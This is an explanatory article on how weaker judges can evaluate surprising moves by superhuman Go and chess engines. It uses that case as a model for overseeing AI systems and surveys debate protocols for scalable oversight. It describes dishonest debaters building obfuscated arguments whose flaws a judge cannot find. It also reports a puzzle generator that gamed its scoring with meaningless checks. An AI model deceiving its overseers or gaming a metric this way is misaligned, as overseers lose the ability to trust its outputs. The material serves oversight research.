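# Telling brilliant moves from blunders in opaque AI systems before their effects appear

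## What makes a move brilliant, a blunder or merely surprising

Computer programs now play chess and Go far better than any person, and they sometimes choose moves that strong players find wrong or pointless. Some of these moves turn out to be the best on the board and others are errors, but people watching often cannot tell which, because checking a move takes the very skill in which the program exceeds them. The same difficulty arises wherever a system decides better than the people who supervise it. Board games are convenient for studying it because the rules are exact and a stronger program can re-examine a decision years later.

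Here, an engine is a program that plays a board game. AlphaGo and KataGo play Go, and Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero play chess. A judge is a person or another engine that tries to tell whether a decision was good.

### How an engine picks a move

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, became a model for later systems. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Its designers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The value network forecasts who will win from a given position, expressed as a single number. AlphaGo then tests the policy network's suggestions by searching many moves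 ahead and using the value network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the successor, AlphaZero, which merged the two networks into one. AlphaZero trains without human games, starting from random play and learning only from games against itself.

KataGo works in much the same way, and Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that steers its search. Each run through the tree of continuations (a "playout") takes, at every position, the move with the highest score on this formula:

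score = V + 1.1 × P × √(playouts so far through all moves) ÷ (1 + playouts so far through this move)

V is the average value of the positions that search has examined beneath the move, and P is the probability the network gives the move before any search. Suppose search has run 100 playouts. The natural move has P = 0.50, 80 playouts and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. An odd-looking move has P = 0.02 and a single playout, which returned 0.40. It scores 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51, so it gets the next playout. If its values stay high, it keeps getting more playouts. If the 0.40 was a fluke, its average falls and search returns to the natural move. AlphaGo finally plays the move with the most playouts, so it can choose a move that the network initially gave a very low probability.

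Search can also miss a good odd move. Wu noticed in informal tests that such a move might get a poor first evaluation and never be looked at again. During training, KataGo therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities and forces a minimum number of playouts on the moves that the noise brings up. Wu then had to remove most of those forced playouts from the training data, because the great majority of such moves are bad. An odd move that a strong engine chooses after search is more likely to be good than one picked at random, but it is hard to know how far to trust the search.

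Stockfish comes from an older tradition of chess engines that rely more on searching many positions. In the 2017 comparison by Silver and colleagues, it examined 70 million positions a second, against AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and scored them using handwritten features. Recent versions use a neural network for scoring too.

Wu published KataGo's code and trained networks, so anyone can run the program at home and see the probability, value and playout count of every candidate move, along with the continuation it expects. But those figures only show what the engine prefers, not why. V is an average over many network outputs, each computed from millions of learned weights, and the Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in a 2026 interview, "We don't know what the weights are doing". An engine with public code is still opaque in the sense that people cannot read its reasons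 for a decision off the code or the weights in a form they can check.

### True value, win estimate and the cost of a move

The true value of a position is the result if both sides play perfectly from that point. In chess it is a win, a draw or a loss. A finished game has a known result, and any earlier position is worth as much as the best position the player to move can reach, so every position has a true value. For most positions, nobody can compute it. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has roughly 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, which gives about 10^124 possible sequences of moves. For Go, they estimate about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, which gives about 10^360.

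In place of the true value, engines produce a win estimate, their own figure for the chance of winning. AlphaGo's value network was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program's policy had played against itself, so it predicts the outcome when that policy plays both sides. AlphaGo's designers hoped this prediction would be close to the true value, but it can differ for two reasons. The network may mispredict the policy's games, or the policy may misplay the position, so that even an accurate prediction of its games is a wrong estimate of the true value.

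Every win estimate similarly depends on assumptions about who is playing. The free chess site Lichess converts Stockfish's evaluation into a winning percentage using the results of games among players rated 2300. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* points out that grandmasters in slow games convert an advantage of a pawn and a half far more often than club players do in blitz. Chess.com includes the player's own rating in the calculation, according to its help page *How are moves classified?*. The same position can therefore have several winning percentages, each correct for a different pool of players.

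The cost of a move is the value before it minus the value after it. Lichess's formula, slightly simplified, is

winning percentage = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

where c is Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Take a level position, c = 0, which gives 50%. A player makes a move that leaves c at −300, which gives 24.9%. The move cost 25.1 percentage points, and most players would call it a blunder. Now let another player slip from +1000 to +700. The loss in centipawns is the same, but the percentage goes from 97.5 to 92.9 and the cost is only 4.6 points.

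Lichess remarks that, from an engine's standpoint, "good moves don't exist". If a strong move is available, the position's true value already reflects it, so the best any move can do is preserve that value. In practice the displayed estimate sometimes rises after a move. Chess Engine Lab attributes this to limited search: once the move is on the board, the engine in effect searches one step deeper. A jump in the evaluation after a baffling move therefore means that the earlier estimate was too low.

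From here on, a blunder means a decision that makes the *true* value clearly worse, whatever happens afterwards. A 25-point drop in a win estimate is good evidence of a blunder but doesn't prove one, because that level position may have gone from a draw to a loss, or it may still be a draw that is now harder to hold.

### Three standards that can disagree

Whether a move was good depends on the standard used to judge it. Perfect play is the clearest standard and the least available. It is also coarser than people expect, because in a won position every move that keeps the win counts as equally good, including one that makes the rest of the game needlessly hard. Much also depends on what counts as the result. Lantz recalls that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and would give away points when ahead, which looked slack to players who judge a game by counting points. Such a move may reduce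 the margin of victory without making a win less likely.

Nearly everyone instead uses the opinion of a stronger judge. When a website marks a move as a blunder, an engine with more search has rated it poorly. This works well as long as the judge is stronger in that particular position. Morse says that commentaries by Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, describe some of the moves KataGo recommends as errors. The weakness of this standard is that it is hard to establish whether Shin was right in each case without an even stronger judge.

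A move can also be judged by its effect on the actual opponent. Engineers at Duolingo, whose language app also teaches chess, observe that a player only needs to play better than the opponent, not perfectly. They wanted their software to recognise brilliant moves as people do, including some that a purely optimal engine would never consider. A trap, for example, may lose to the right reply but still be an excellent practical choice against someone who won't find that reply.

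In 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, which Morse reckons was worth about 18.5 points, and won two. He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he had given back about seven. Morse believes that Shin gave up many of those points on purpose to simplify the rest of the game. An engine counting points would mark each concession as a small mistake, but the concessions were a sound way to beat this opponent from that position.

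KataGo has a handicap mode built on a similar idea. In Morse's account, its developers trained a version with many playouts against one with few, so that it learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to refute. The mode was off during the match, but KataGo's opening move in the first game (move 3, after Shin's two handicap stones) looked so strange that Shin concluded the engine was trying to exploit him. He played too cautiously, then overcompensated, and lost. A good part of the move's effect came from how Shin interpreted it, whatever its true value.

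### Surprise is a fact about the judge

The same move can surprise a club player but not a grandmaster, even though its quality is the same for both once the standard for judging it is fixed. A single program can also rate a move as both good and unlikely. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons from AlphaGo's published design that its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol needed a very high value from search to overcome a very low predicted chance that a human would play it.

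A brilliant move looks wrong or pointless to a competent judge but is at least as good as the moves that judge would have chosen. A surprising move that loses a lot is a blunder. Plenty of surprising moves are neither, since they lose little and gain nothing over the ordinary choice. Many blunders surprise nobody when they are played, because the judge would have made the same mistake.

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, turned the idea into something a computer can measure. A shallow search stands in for intuition and a deep search for a more accurate verdict, and a move counts as counter-intuitive when the first passes over it and the second prefers it. They tried several ways of scoring the gap and tuned the weights on 84 positions that people had sorted by hand. Two ingredients survived. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional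 Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, restate the result compactly:

counter-intuitiveness = 0.8 × (d ÷ 50) − 0.1 × (m ÷ 9)

Here d is the depth, roughly the number of half-moves ahead, at which Stockfish first finds the best move, and m is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. Captures count against a move because players look at them first. The threshold is 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs depth 7 or more to find it, while a move that captures a queen needs depth 13 or more. Of a million positions from ordinary games, 0.71% met the threshold.

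The measure agrees only partly with people's judgments. On 41 further hand-sorted positions, it reached an average precision of 0.74, where 1 would mean that every position people had called counter-intuitive ranked above all the others. That figure is slightly inflated because Feng and colleagues used the same 41 positions to choose between versions of the score. When they trained a program to produce high-scoring positions, some of its output exploited the engine by letting the defender give a string of meaningless checks. These pushed the solution deeper into the search, making the position harder for Stockfish but no cleverer. Depth measures how far one particular engine must search to find a solution, and the "accurate" verdict at the end still comes from a stronger judge and may not match the true value.

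In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) analysed 820 moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant. They used two engines, Leela Chess Zero and Maia, which imitates human players of modest strength. Leela's evaluations of the brilliant moves tended to be poor after a search of ten positions and to rise as the search grew to 100,000. Maia's evaluations started lower and never rose as high. A move's strength alone was a rather weak predictor of whether people would call it brilliant. A classifier given only Leela's estimate of the winning chances at full search told brilliant moves from others 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier also given the changes in evaluation during the search and the shape of the tree of continuations reached 79%. Artificially lowering Maia's evaluation of a move raised its predicted brilliance, as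 the definition requires, but only by about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

All of this assumes that somebody can run the deeper search. If a move looks bad at every depth an observer can search, the observer can't tell whether it is a blunder or a brilliant move whose benefit appears only at greater depth.

### Why the result does not settle it

A game's result doesn't reliably show whether a particular move was good, because later moves also affect it. At the 2026 Candidates tournament, Javokhir Sindarov built a winning position against Matthias Blübaum over several moves, lost the advantage with one, and drew. The draw is not evidence against the moves that built the advantage. A blunder likewise goes unpunished when the opponent misses the reply that exploits it.

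The rest of the outcome depends on chance or, in games without dice, on the unpredictability of the players. If one choice wins 70% of the time and another 60%, and each is tried once, the results will differ in 46% of such pairs. In 39% of those, the worse choice wins. Engines face the same problem when they learn. Wu describes the outcome of a game as a single noisy result from which the network can only guess what went wrong, and KataGo needed 4.2 million games in its main training run to average out the noise. A person reviewing one decision has only one result, but experiments on outcome bias show that people still rely on it to judge the decision.

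The supervisor of a stronger system may see it make a decision that no competent person would have made, for reasons the supervisor cannot read. The outcome will be only weak evidence of whether the decision was good. How much can anyone establish about the decision before its effects appear? How much more can re-analysis settle later, with extra time, a stronger engine or an exact solution? Where a wrong decision does harm, somebody has to accept or override it before either question is fully answered.

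## What a weaker judge can infer from a surprising move: the theory

A supervisor who must judge moves before their effects appear could accept every move. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, argued for something close to this during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. He qualified the argument after AlphaGo lost the fourth game.

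### The argument for deference

Suppose a Go professional thinks X is the best move, but AlphaGo plays Y. In Yudkowsky's view, the professional should conclude that X was worse than it looked or that Y was better than it looked, not that AlphaGo made a mistake.

The argument holds even if AlphaGo is imperfect. Yudkowsky compares its moves to the prices of heavily traded shares, which sometimes change sharply, though an ordinary investor can't predict the direction. Similarly, AlphaGo makes mistakes, but people can't tell which moves they are. Someone who thinks they have spotted one, like someone who thinks they have spotted a profitable pattern in the S&P 500 by eye, is very probably wrong, even if their reasons sound sensible.

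The claim can be put more exactly. Let v(X) and v(Y) be the true values of the positions after the two moves, and let J be everything the judge knows, including the judge's own preference for X. Deference is right when

average of v(Y) − v(X), given J, ≥ 0

This condition can hold even if some of the Ys are blunders. It fails only if the judge can recognise a group of cases in which X does better on average. Such a judge could become stronger than AlphaGo by playing X in those cases and copying AlphaGo in all others, which would be remarkable for a much weaker player.

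According to Yudkowsky, people could predict early chess programs from their habits, such as moving the queen too often. With a modern engine, he thinks, a human master's best guess at the next move is just the master's best guess at the winning move. Anyone who could predict how the engine's moves regularly differ from winning ones would have found a weakness in it.

He also distinguishes two ways a move can be beyond a judge. In the first, the judge never thought of it, because the engine searches more possibilities than a person has time for. In the second, the judge can't see the point of the move even when shown it. His example is someone in the 11th century who has unlimited time to consider ways to cool a house, but only the knowledge of that era. Evaporating water indoors might look promising, because sweat cools the body. But the plans for an air conditioner would look like nonsense,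 because the person wouldn't know how pressure and heat are related.

A judge who overlooked a brilliant move may recognize its strength once shown it, as with the solution to a chess puzzle. But if the judge still can't see the move's point, studying it won't distinguish it from a blunder. The rest of the game may help, though it shows only one of the opponent's many possible replies.

### Superhuman with bugs

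After the loss, Yudkowsky suggested that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too good for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn its flaws and sometimes beat it. He conceded that this window might be wider than he had thought.

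The loss also fits a simpler explanation, that AlphaGo was only somewhat better than Lee, and one game can't settle which is right. But the combination Yudkowsky described did appear in later engines. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes a program trained to find and exploit bugs in KataGo.

Yudkowsky still applied the original argument to chess, where he thought engines had left the buggy stage years earlier. That is a claim about how often chess engines blunder and whether people can recognise when they do. If a system's errors cluster in recognisable situations, even a weak player may be right to distrust it there. How much a judge should defer therefore depends on how often the system blunders and how well the judge's objections separate blunders from good moves.

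### What an objection is worth

Suppose a system blunders once in 1,000 moves. The judge flags moves that look like mistakes, which include 80% of the blunders and 5% of the good moves. In 100,000 moves, the judge flags 80 of the 100 blunders and 4,995 of the 99,900 good moves. So 80 of the 5,075 flagged moves, or about 1.6%, are blunders.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of blunders flagged ÷ share of good moves flagged)

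The odds of a blunder start at 1 to 999. The flag multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, which gives 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62. Although the judge in this example is quite good, 98% of the moves it flags are not blunders. For half of its flags to be right while it still catches 80% of blunders, the judge would have to flag only 0.08% of good moves. A low blunder rate is therefore enough to make Yudkowsky's advice sound here.

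If the system blunders once in 20 moves, a move with the same flag is a blunder about 46% of the time. A single engine might blunder once in 1,000 moves overall but once in 20 within a blind spot. A judge who recognises the blind spot should start from the higher rate.

A second judge helps only by adding information. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first judge's among both good moves and blunders. If both judges flag the move, the second flag multiplies the odds of a blunder by 16 again, raising the chance from 1.6% to about 20%. If the second judge always makes the same errors as the first, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 1.6%. Most pairs of judges fall between these two cases. If the second judge flags 90% of the blunders and 50% of the good moves that the first has flagged, its flag multiplies the odds by only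 1.8, and the chance of a blunder rises to 2.8%.

Independence is hard to get. Players who learned from the same books dislike the same shapes, and two copies of an engine share their weights. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three to seven AI judges on scientific and technical claims. No method of combining the judgments significantly improved accuracy, even as the panels grew. Shared errors would produce that result, though the experiment doesn't show that they were the cause. Among human judges, voting weighted by confidence or a similar measure can do better. In the same study, weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% before the judges read a debate to 65.3% afterwards.

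### When to override

A judge who thinks a move is probably good may still be right to reject it. Let p be the chance that it is a blunder. Rejecting it avoids some harm if it is a blunder and loses some benefit if it is good. On average, rejection pays when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × benefit lost

Dividing both sides by p and by the benefit shows that the harm must be more than (1 − p) ÷ p times the benefit. This ratio is the odds that the move is good. When p is 1.6%, the harm must be more than about 62 times the benefit.

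| Situation | Chance of a blunder | Harm must exceed benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, one blunder in 1,000 moves | 1.6% | 62 |
| A second flag from a judge with the same blind spots | 1.6% | 62 |
| A second flag from a partly independent judge | 2.8% | 35 |
| A second flag from a fully independent judge | 20% | 3.9 |
| One flag, one blunder in 20 moves | 46% | 1.2 |

Suppose a blunder in a chess game would lower the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, while replacing a good move with the judge's own would lower it by 2. The harm is then 12.5 times the benefit, so the judge should accept the move after one flag and reject it after two independent ones. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the judge should reject every flagged move, even though it would lose about 62 good moves for each blunder it stopped. The deference argument amounts to the claim that this rule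 never favours rejection when the stakes are the game itself.

In applying the rule, the harm avoided must be net of any harm the replacement may do, and a weaker player's replacement may itself be a blunder. The required ratio also depends heavily on the blunder rate. If the true rate is one in 500, the ratio falls from 62 to 31. Rates this low are hard to establish because 3,000 re-examined moves without a blunder would only just support, at 95% confidence, a rate below one in 1,000.

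Sometimes the judge can also check a move before deciding whether to accept it. In the chess example, a judge who accepts every flagged move unchecked loses an average of 0.016 × 25, or about 0.4 points, per flagged move, so a conclusive check would be worth up to that much.

### When checking is easier than finding

The judge in the Bayes example flags moves on general impression. A judge who objects only when able to show a winning reply will object less often but with better reason. Suppose this judge flags 10% of blunders and 0.01% of good moves. A flag then multiplies the odds that a move is a blunder by 1,000, so if one move in 1,000 is a blunder, about half of the flagged moves are blunders.

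Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. In chess, a beginner who can't find a checkmate in one move can still verify it by checking that the king can't escape and that no piece can capture the attacker or block the check. In both cases the answer comes with short evidence that a weaker judge can test.

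A claim that a move is the best one usually has no such evidence, because it covers every alternative and every reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the difference using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let q be a question and H the judge's test, which returns yes or no. At the easiest level, the judge can apply H(q) directly. At the next, the judge can't find an answer x but can check one, so the question is whether some x passes H(q, x). At the third, the judge can test an answer only against an objection, so the question is whether there is some x for which H(q, x, y) returns yes for every objection y.

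A player has a forced win in chess if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on until checkmate. Each turn adds a layer of branches. A judge can't inspect them all, but may not have to if two strong players pick out the ones that matter.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues propose having two strong systems debate each other. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

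In Irving and colleagues' Go example, a novice can't assess a move by AlphaZero, but another copy of AlphaZero can supply the best countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. The result is evidence about the first move but doesn't settle whether that move was good. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur who has seen a whole game may still not know which moves were mistakes. Playing the game out after both X and Y would give a fairer comparison. Even then, if both copies share a blind spot, neither will find the refutation, just as a second judge with the same blind spots as the first adds nothing.

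Their example of counting primes shows how a debate can reduce a large claim to one the judge can check. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. At least one of the two figures is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only had to add, subtract and test that number.

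If both sides argue perfectly and the debate has polynomial length, this method can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

The judge may need to do only a very small part of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step as wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. For a calculation built from about a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob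 always finds an error if there is one.

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. It also requires debaters who are about equally strong and trained to play close to their best, and a judge who decides the final narrow question correctly, even though people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. An honest admission that a question is too hard would be acceptable, but a successful lie "could be disastrous".

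"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to name one false digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, accuracy was 74.4%.

Carro and colleagues tested the assumption about judges more directly. Two copies of a strong language model argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and the judges chose between them. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Hearing a single adviser argue for one side didn't help. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. One model improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not statistically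 significant. Even after the improvement, a human judge's verdict is weak evidence. If errors are evenly spread between the two answers, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

*VeRA* (2026) reports a test on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, in which debate improved the reliability of approvals much more than that of rejections. A single AI judge wrongly accepted an average of 24.7 answers per run, and debate cut this to 3.0. Wrong rejections fell only from 27.7 to 21.0. Approval by the single judge multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 3, and approval after debate multiplied them by about 29. A rejection multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by only 1.7 before debate and 2.7 after. Debate used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

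### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can easily refute a lie only if they can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is known to have factors, although nobody has found them. The honest debater uses a standard test for primes to show that the factors exist. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without locating a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, nearly every claim the judge inspects will be correct.

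Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater finds a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, then repeats the process. After ten such claims for a wrong answer, the chance that all are true is about one in 1,000 if they are independent, but it's possible that nobody knows which are false.

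The honest side may also need a long argument that a single error would ruin. The judge then hears one debater claim that the argument contains an error somewhere and the other deny it. If one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds the error 1% of the time, so seeing no error barely changes the odds that the argument is sound.

The difficulty arises because the 2018 theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced debates in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount, even against a far more powerful liar. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long to write out even when the AI's own version is short. Similarly, a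 strong Go player may recognise a good shape at once but be unable to prove its value to a beginner in a reasonable number of steps.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the doubter estimates probabilities instead of having to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then say where Bob is wrong and whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on the claim she picks, and her reward depends on how far off his estimate was. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

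Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, because she can't find it either.

An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't easily overturn the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study gives at most a 20% chance of overturning the majority. If only 50 of 99 do, one bad study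 among the 50 is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50.

When Alice is dishonest, Bob doesn't need her argument to be stable. The protocol rejects fragile arguments, whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, but it means the protocol doesn't help an honest expert whose proof is long and delicate.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify the verdict on any one surprising move. It also requires that Bob be able to draw on Alice's abilities and use somewhat more computing power than she does. The bound on that extra power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each step, so the factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it uses the true answers to construct him, so training would have to find him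 some other way. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision contains the corrected definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the limitation to averages. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims to examine. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when at most half do. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random from those she cited, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, he would have to check all 50, so he objects that her argument is too fragile.

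When the argument has several layers, those chances multiply. With three layers and ρ = 4, one debate catches the lie at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. With 99 claims at each branching, checking everything would take 970,299 checks. The guarantee applies to each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without using anything about how people reach them.

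The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues still needs stable arguments, and the reasons for a surprising move may not be stable. A move that improves a position in several separate ways can still be good if the analysis is wrong about one of them, but a sacrifice that depends on a 15-move forced sequence may be refuted by a single missed defence. For mathematical claims this delicate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs. The equivalent in a board game is to check every relevant defence by computer. Where the game tree is too large for that, a weaker judge has to rely on the system's record in similar positions.

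## Famous surprising moves, judged at the time and afterwards

Much of what people believe about surprising machine moves comes from a handful of games. In each of the six cases here, experts judged the move when they first saw it, and players or engines later reanalyzed it. The later verdict often differs from the first, and sometimes from the famous story.

### AlphaGo's move 37

On 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally play it closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

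Quartz reported one verdict that week as "It's not a human move", and some people watching thought the move must be a glitch. Michael Redmond, the professional commenting in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming someone had entered it wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that AlphaGo's policy network put the probability of a human player choosing the move at roughly one in 10,000. Because the network had learned from human games, this figure measures how unusual the move would be among people, not whether it was good. The network gives most legal moves almost no probability, and nearly all of those are bad.

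Recent KataGo networks assign the same move a probability of about 25% before any search. KataGo learned from its own games instead of human ones, so its figure reflects what a strong engine tends to play. The two networks' probabilities for the move differ by a factor of 2,500. A professional who has trained with engines for ten years would probably be less shocked by the move than Redmond was.

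AlphaGo's search still had to overcome the move's low probability. KataGo's formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the scale, since it has the same form as AlphaGo's but different constants. With no playouts of its own, a move with P = 0.0001 gets a bonus of 1.1 × 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.11 after a million playouts elsewhere, while a move with P = 0.50 gets 0.55 after one. Bailey adds that the value that made up the difference came from both the value network and a fast program that played the game out to the end. Because the search also involved random sampling, Bailey asks whether the same trained AlphaGo was bound to choose the move.

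It is hard to say when the effect of move 37 showed. AlphaGo won the game, but no fight or capture can be traced back to the move. A weaker player couldn't check it by working through a forced sequence, because its value depended on how useful the resulting shapes would be over the next 50 to 100 moves, which nobody watching could calculate.

Later engines rate move 37 as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one exchange of moves elsewhere. But KataGo's win estimate hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine too, and both players had alternatives that were about equally good.

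The flat estimate is little evidence against the move, since the best any move can do is preserve the value of the position. It does count against the popular story that the move decided the game. In March 2026 the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun told that story, writing that people had at first called the move AlphaGo's mistake. KataGo's analysis does support the newspaper's suggestion that the move wasn't a mistake. Move 37 still meets the definition of a brilliant move, which doesn't require it to be the only good move or the winning one.

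Move 37 baffled commentators hours before the game ended, so the surprise didn't depend on the result. The praise partly did, because in 2016 the only public evidence that the move was good was that AlphaGo chose it and won. If AlphaGo had lost the game through a mistake a hundred moves later, move 37 would have been just as good, but the people who had called it a mistake could have pointed to the defeat. Only later analysis with KataGo judged the move separately from the result, and even that isn't fully independent evidence, because KataGo uses much the same method as AlphaGo and could share some of its errors.

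### Moves that gave points away

Later in the same game, many moves before Lee resigned, AlphaGo gave up some points for no visible return. Many commentators called this a mistake, according to Irpan, an AI researcher who posted his reactions after each game and later published them almost unedited. He suggested that the search had either missed the loss or found that giving up a few points made victory more likely, for instance by forcing a series of replies that left less to go wrong.

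Irpan preferred the second explanation because AlphaGo was built to maximize its chance of winning. Someone on a Go site had suggested that it would choose a 90% chance of winning by one point over an 80% chance of winning by ten. Irpan objected that even this overstated the role of points. AlphaGo's search received only wins and losses, so it compared 90% with 80%, and the margin mattered only if it affected those probabilities.

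Irpan thought AlphaGo's win should make people suspect a deliberate trade. The win is weak evidence of that, because a program with a comfortable lead can waste points by accident and still win. The move may also have been neither a clever trade nor a failure to notice the lost points. When almost every move wins, the program's estimates for them are so close that small random differences in the search can decide which one it plays.

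Better evidence came when engine designers changed the aim. KataGo predicts the score as well as the winner and uses both to choose its moves. Morse told Lantz that KataGo is therefore "no longer slack" and will try to win by more than half a point. The comparison isn't clean, because KataGo is also stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 in other ways. Still, it suggests that AlphaGo gave away points mainly because of its aim, and the commentators were judging its moves by a different one.

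Their own aim made some sense, because a player who can only estimate the score roughly wants a few points in reserve in case the estimate is wrong. Irpan argued that an engine doesn't need this reserve because its win estimate already accounts for the uncertainty. This holds only if the estimate is right. If AlphaGo had misjudged a group of stones elsewhere, it might have needed the points it gave away.

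### Move 78 and the reply to it

AlphaGo did misjudge a position badly two games later, in game 4 on 13 March. It was in a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee wedged a white stone between black ones near the centre at move 78. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). The Chinese professional Gu Li called it "God's Move". AlphaGo's reply at move 79 attracted less attention. Irpan, who pieced the game together from online commentary, wrote that the reply wasn't an obvious mistake and that some professionals had been considering it too.

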